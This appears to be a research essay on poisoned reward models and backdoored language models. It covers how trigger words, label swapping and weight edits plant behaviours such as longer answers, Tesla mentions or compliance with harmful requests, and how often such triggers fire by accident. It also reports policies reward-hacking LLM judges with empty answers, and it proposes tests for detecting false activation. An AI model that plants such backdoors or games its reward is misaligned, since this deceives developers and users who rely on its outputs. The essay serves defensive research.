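Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) used ordinary text as the trigger in *RLHFPoison*, a question beginning with "How". The planted behaviour was a longer answer, which costs more when a provider charges by length. They swapped the labels of 5% of the pairs in a publicly available safety dataset, choosing "How" questions where the rejected answer was much longer than the preferred one. They trained a reward model on this data, then used PPO to train a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA policy against that model.

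The poisoned policy wrote a longer answer than a clean policy on 70.15% of "How" questions and on 54.37% of other questions. Two clean policies from separate training runs would each write the longer answer about half the time, or less often if some answers tie, so the 54.37% figure does not mean that the backdoor went off on more than half of ordinary questions.

Wang and colleagues trained only one clean policy for this comparison, but another of their runs produced something close to a second one. In that run, they swapped labels on randomly chosen pairs in Anthropic's harmlessness data, and the attack failed. The reward model favoured long answers no more often than before, and the policy's average answer stayed at about 42 tokens. That policy still wrote the longer answer on 42.74% of prompts. If the chance level is 43%, the "How" attack added about 27 points on "How" questions and 12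 on the others. If ties in length are rarer on the safety dataset, the chance level there is higher, and the 12 points could be as few as 4.

| | "How" questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Clean reward model ranks the longer answer higher | 32.9% | 43.6% |
| Poisoned reward model ranks the longer answer higher | 64.8% | 44.3% |
| Average answer, clean policy | 65.3 tokens | 62.3 tokens |
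| Average answer, poisoned policy | 80.8 tokens | 71.1 tokens |

The reward model's ranking of long answers to other questions barely changed, but the policy's answers to those questions grew by 14%, or nine tokens. PPO rewarded long answers to "How" questions, and because the same weights produce every answer, the policy may have learned to answer other questions at greater length too. The reward model may also have raised the scores of long answers by too little to reverse many test rankings. The increase could instead be variation between PPO runs. That is less likely, though still possible, because when Wang and colleagues planted the same trigger with randomly chosen pairs, answers to other questions were one token shorter than the clean policy's.

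The same mismatch appears in safety. On questions without "How", the policy's rate of harmful answers rose from 8.5% to 14.3%, and to 19.6% with randomly chosen pairs. The reward models' accuracy at telling safe answers from harmful ones stayed at 70% throughout, so a developer who tested only the reward model would have found nothing wrong on ordinary questions.

### Why a common word makes a weak trigger

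Suppose an attacker adds a word to some prompts and swaps the labels, and the same word also occurs in honest prompts. If the model reacts to the word alone, the two groups compete. Let a be the share of all pairs that are poisoned, and b the share that are honest and contain the word. The loss on these pairs is smallest at a margin of

log(b / a).

When a is 3%, a word found in 0.01% of honest pairs gives a margin of −5.7, so the model completely reverses the honest ranking. A word found in 3% of honest pairs gives a margin of 0. At 9% the margin is 1.1, and the model keeps the honest ranking. The formula assumes that honest labels never contradict each other, and it ignores the word's position, which the model could use to tell poisoned pairs from honest ones.

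Fu and colleagues compared eight triggers in DPO models. They added each trigger to 3% of the pairs and rewarded answers that mention Tesla. The table shows the rise in the share of answers that mention Tesla, compared with a clean model. For prompts without the trigger, it shows the size of the change but not its direction.

| Trigger | Llama-3-8b, with trigger | Llama-3-8b, without | Qwen-1.5-14b, with trigger | Qwen-1.5-14b, without |
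|---|---|---|---|---|
| "SUDO" | 96.57 | 0.01 | 99.36 | 0.06 |
| "energy saving mode" | 93.62 | 0.00 | 99.54 | 0.08 |
| "take a nap" | 84.53 | 0.15 | 95.64 | 0.13 |
| "think" | 56.81 | 0.13 | 87.66 | 0.16 |
| Five dots | 20.57 | 0.07 | 1.87 | 0.32 |
| "please" | 6.71 | 0.25 | 3.41 | 1.36 |
| "What do you think?" | 5.61 | 0.47 | 64.83 | 0.55 |
| ":)" | 5.09 | 0.14 | 48.26 | 0.25 |

The formula predicts the contrast between "energy saving mode" and "please". "Think" does not fit, since it is a common word and still worked more than half the time. Fu and colleagues observe that the best triggers clash with the surrounding text, which may explain the exception. A request can naturally end in "please", a smiley, a row of dots or "What do you think?", but hardly any request ends in a bare "think". How well a trigger works may depend on how often honest prompts contain it in the place where the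 attacker puts it. Nobody has counted this, so the explanation is a guess.

The honest pairs also counteract the backdoor less directly here than in an attack that swaps labels. The preferred answer in a poisoned pair is the original good answer with Tesla worked into it, so a model can rank the pair correctly without relying on either Tesla or the trigger. An honest pair containing "please" has no Tesla in either answer, so a bonus for Tesla leaves the margin between them unchanged. DPO still raises the probability of honest answers that don't mention Tesla, which somewhat discourages the policy from mentioning it.

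An explicit reward model trained on the same pairs would lack even that pressure. It could learn to reward Tesla after any prompt, because almost no pair would penalize it for doing so. The poisoned pairs in *Best-of-Venom* had no trigger and taught this kind of general bonus. If the same happened with Fu and colleagues' pairs, the trigger would make little difference to the reward model, and false activation would be normal.

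In the DPO models, ordinary prompts seldom set off the behaviour. The largest change in Tesla mentions on prompts without the trigger was 1.36 points, in the Qwen model whose trigger was "please". This was almost certainly a rise, because a fall of that size would require a clean model to mention Tesla in at least 1.36% of its answers. The change was two-fifths of the 3.41-point effect of adding "please", so the model barely distinguished prompts with the planted word from prompts without it.

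### Trigger length and an everyday word

Longer triggers are set off by accident less often. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, fine-tuned language models to react to triggers of one to five words, chosen from a field such as medicine or video streaming, anywhere in a prompt. They then ran 5,000 general instructions through each model. The table gives the share that activated the backdoor.

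| Model | One word | Two words | Three words | Four words | Five words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 1.2% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Mistral-Nemo, 12 billion | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| gpt-oss, 20 billion | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The planted behaviour was a particular sequence of software commands that a clean model has no reason to issue, so these rates need no correction for a clean model's behaviour. For Qwen, the 1.2% rate with a one-word trigger is 60 instructions out of 5,000, and the 0.1% rate with a five-word trigger is five. Counts this small are not enough to distinguish a four-word trigger from a five-word one. In a service that handles a million prompts a day, these rates would mean 12,000 accidental activations a day with a one-word trigger and 1,000 with a five-word trigger.

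The rates in the table are for general instructions, few of which concern medicine or streaming. Users of a medical assistant would type some or all of the trigger words far more often. Fragments of a trigger often work on their own, so the rate among these users could be much higher.

In *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors*, Yin, Han and colleagues (2026) edited the weights of Llama-3-8B-Instruct directly, rather than training on poisoned data, so that a trigger would make it comply with harmful requests. With the rare string "cf" as the trigger, the model gave harmful answers to 53.5% of test requests containing it and 2.3% of those without it. With the everyday word "here", the figures were 65.9% and 61.3%. The unedited model gave harmful answers to 1.4% of requests without a trigger.

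Fu and colleagues' models barely learned to respond to the trigger "please", whereas Yin and colleagues' edited model misbehaved almost regardless of whether its trigger, "here", was present. In training, honest pairs containing the trigger word counteract the backdoor at every step. Yin and colleagues designed their edit to leave behavior on a sample of clean prompts unchanged, but they conclude that "here" is too entangled with ordinary text for that to work. A reward model poisoned with label-swapped preference pairs also trains on honest pairs, so it seems less likely than the edited model to misbehave without its trigger. Wang and colleagues' results support this, since their reward model had a common word as its trigger and its rankings changed sharply on "How" questions but hardly at all on others.

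### Why an accuracy test misses a rare lookalike

A poisoned reward model keeps its accuracy on ordinary pairs, and the usual test sets are too small to reveal false activation. Suppose a phrase resembling the trigger occurs in 1 of every 1,000 prompts. A test set of 2,200 pairs, about the size Rando and Tramèr used, would contain about two such prompts on average, and about one in nine such test sets would contain none.

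If the phrase turns both rankings from right to wrong, accuracy falls by 0.1 points. The standard error of an accuracy of 74% measured on 2,200 pairs is

√(0.74 × 0.26 / 2,200) = 0.009,

or 0.9 points, about ten times the effect. A drop of 0.1 points would reach two standard errors only with a test set of about 770,000 pairs. The real drop would probably be smaller still, since a trigger that reverses rankings also corrects some wrong ones.

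During policy training, the reward model scores far more text than the test set contains. If it scores ten million answers, about 10,000 of them respond to a prompt containing the phrase. An error too rare to see in testing can therefore occur thousands of times in training.

### What the policy learns from the errors

The effect on the policy should depend on whether the trigger appears in the prompt or the answer. If text in an answer resembles the trigger and raises the score, reinforcement learning can make the policy write that text more often, which leads to more inflated scores. Reinforcement learning cannot make such text more common in prompts, because the policy does not write them.

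Several experiments support the first half of this argument, although none used a lookalike. Wang and colleagues also swapped 5% of the labels to favour answers with more exclamation marks, with no trigger in the prompt. Exclamation marks appeared in 1.70% of the clean policy's answers and 76.31% of the poisoned policy's. Baumgärtner and colleagues found that one round of training on the answers a poisoned reward model picked often doubled the frequency of the planted opinion. They also infer that poisoning the reward model alone would probably fail if the policy seldom mentioned the subject already. If so, a lookalike that the policy almost never writes would be safe, because it would almost never be rewarded.

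Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied that condition with language models that judged mathematics answers. Nobody had poisoned these judges, but they sometimes accepted empty answers such as a lone "{". *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) also reports that symbols and opening phrases with no solution can fool such judges. Lyu and colleagues defined a bad pattern's exposure as how often the starting policy wrote it multiplied by how often the judge accepted it, scaled to the number of answers in a training step.

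Exposure, measured in rewards per step of 256 answers, predicted which pattern the policy would exploit first in all 12 of the main runs in which it exploited any, while the judge's acceptance rate alone predicted it in 6. The patterns had earned between 234 and 804 rewards before they took off, and no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took off in the main runs. The base policy wrote such patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers, so the researchers had to plant them by fine-tuning before the policy exploited any.

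If the judge always rewarded a lookalike that appears in 1 of every 1,000 answers, the lookalike's exposure would be 0.26 rewards per step. That is well below 1.92, so it would probably not take off in a 300-step run like theirs. But over ten million answers it would earn 10,000 rewards, many times more than enough if takeoff needs a roughly fixed number of rewards, as Lyu and colleagues suggest.

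That extension is an inference. Their judge accepts or rejects an answer, while a reward model adds a bonus that may be too small to outweigh the answer's other faults. Their policy also exploited the judge only on hard problems, where it rarely earned a reward legitimately. The policy would likewise gain most from a lookalike on prompts where it cannot otherwise score well.

There is less evidence on prompt lookalikes. In the harmlessness data, a lookalike found in 1 prompt in 1,000 would appear in about 43 prompts, and Rando and Tramèr needed about 2,100 prompts with the full trigger before their policy misbehaved. A lookalike that rare would therefore probably teach a policy little in one pass over data of that size. In much larger runs, the policy could learn to answer those prompts badly, but the reward model's errors would still affect only 1 prompt in 1,000.

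In the "How" experiment, the policy's answers changed on questions where the reward model's rankings had hardly changed, so a policy may carry what it learns on triggered prompts over to others. The damage could also spread within a conversation, because the model's earlier replies form part of the next prompt. If the policy writes a lookalike of a prompt trigger in one reply, it could set off the trigger in the next turn. No experiment appears to have tested whether training on poisoned scores encourages this.

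### How a developer could test for false activation

The simplest way to improve on an accuracy test is to insert the suspected lookalike into every prompt instead of waiting for it to occur. With the 2,200-pair test set, this gives about 1,600 correctly ranked pairs to examine rather than two. If none of them flips, the true flip rate is below about 0.2% with 95% confidence. The developer should run the same test on several clean models and subtract their flip rate.

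Souly and colleagues scored ordinary prompts and prompts with near triggers separately, and a developer should do the same. A model can score perfectly on ordinary prompts just because none of them contain near triggers. For a trigger defined by meaning, a developer can create near triggers by changing one property at a time, as Haselhorst and colleagues did with the topic and tone of their Harry Potter trigger.

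A flip rate needs a frequency beside it before it says anything about users. For a set of phrases that do not overlap,

false activations per prompt = sum over phrases S of f(S) × e(S),

where f(S) is the share of real prompts that contain S and e(S) is the extra flip rate that poisoning causes. A phrase in 1 of 10 prompts with an extra flip rate of 0.5% causes 500 false activations per million prompts. A phrase in 1 of 1,000 prompts with a rate of 20% causes 200, although it looks much worse in an insertion test.

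A developer who does not know the trigger cannot write lookalikes, but can use the large pool of scored answers. This requires a second reward model, trained on preferences from a different source, as a reference. Baumgärtner and colleagues recommend separate sources for the reward model's data and the policy's fine-tuning data as a defence, and an independent set of preferences could also be used to train the reference model. For each prompt, the developer takes two answers scored by the suspect model and records the margin, which is the score of the answer the reference model ranks higher minus the score of the other. The developer then looks for phrases whose prompts have unusually low margins.

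With eight answers per prompt, 10,000 scored answers come from 1,250 prompts. If margins have a standard deviation of 1.5, their average over those prompts has a standard error of about 0.04, so a phrase that lowers margins by 0.3 shifts the average by about seven standard errors. If the averages follow a normal distribution, a cutoff of five standard errors would leave about a 3% chance of any false alarm among 100,000 phrases. Two clean reward models can disagree systematically about a subject, so each phrase that passes the cutoff still needs an insertion test.

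The developer should test the policy too, because the "How" attack changed answers that looked unaffected in the reward model's rankings. This test requires at least two clean policies trained with different random seeds. For answer triggers, the developer can check how often the starting policy writes each suspect phrase before reinforcement learning begins. Lyu and colleagues needed 4,000 sampled answers for each starting policy and set of problems, about 5% of the number generated in one of their training runs.
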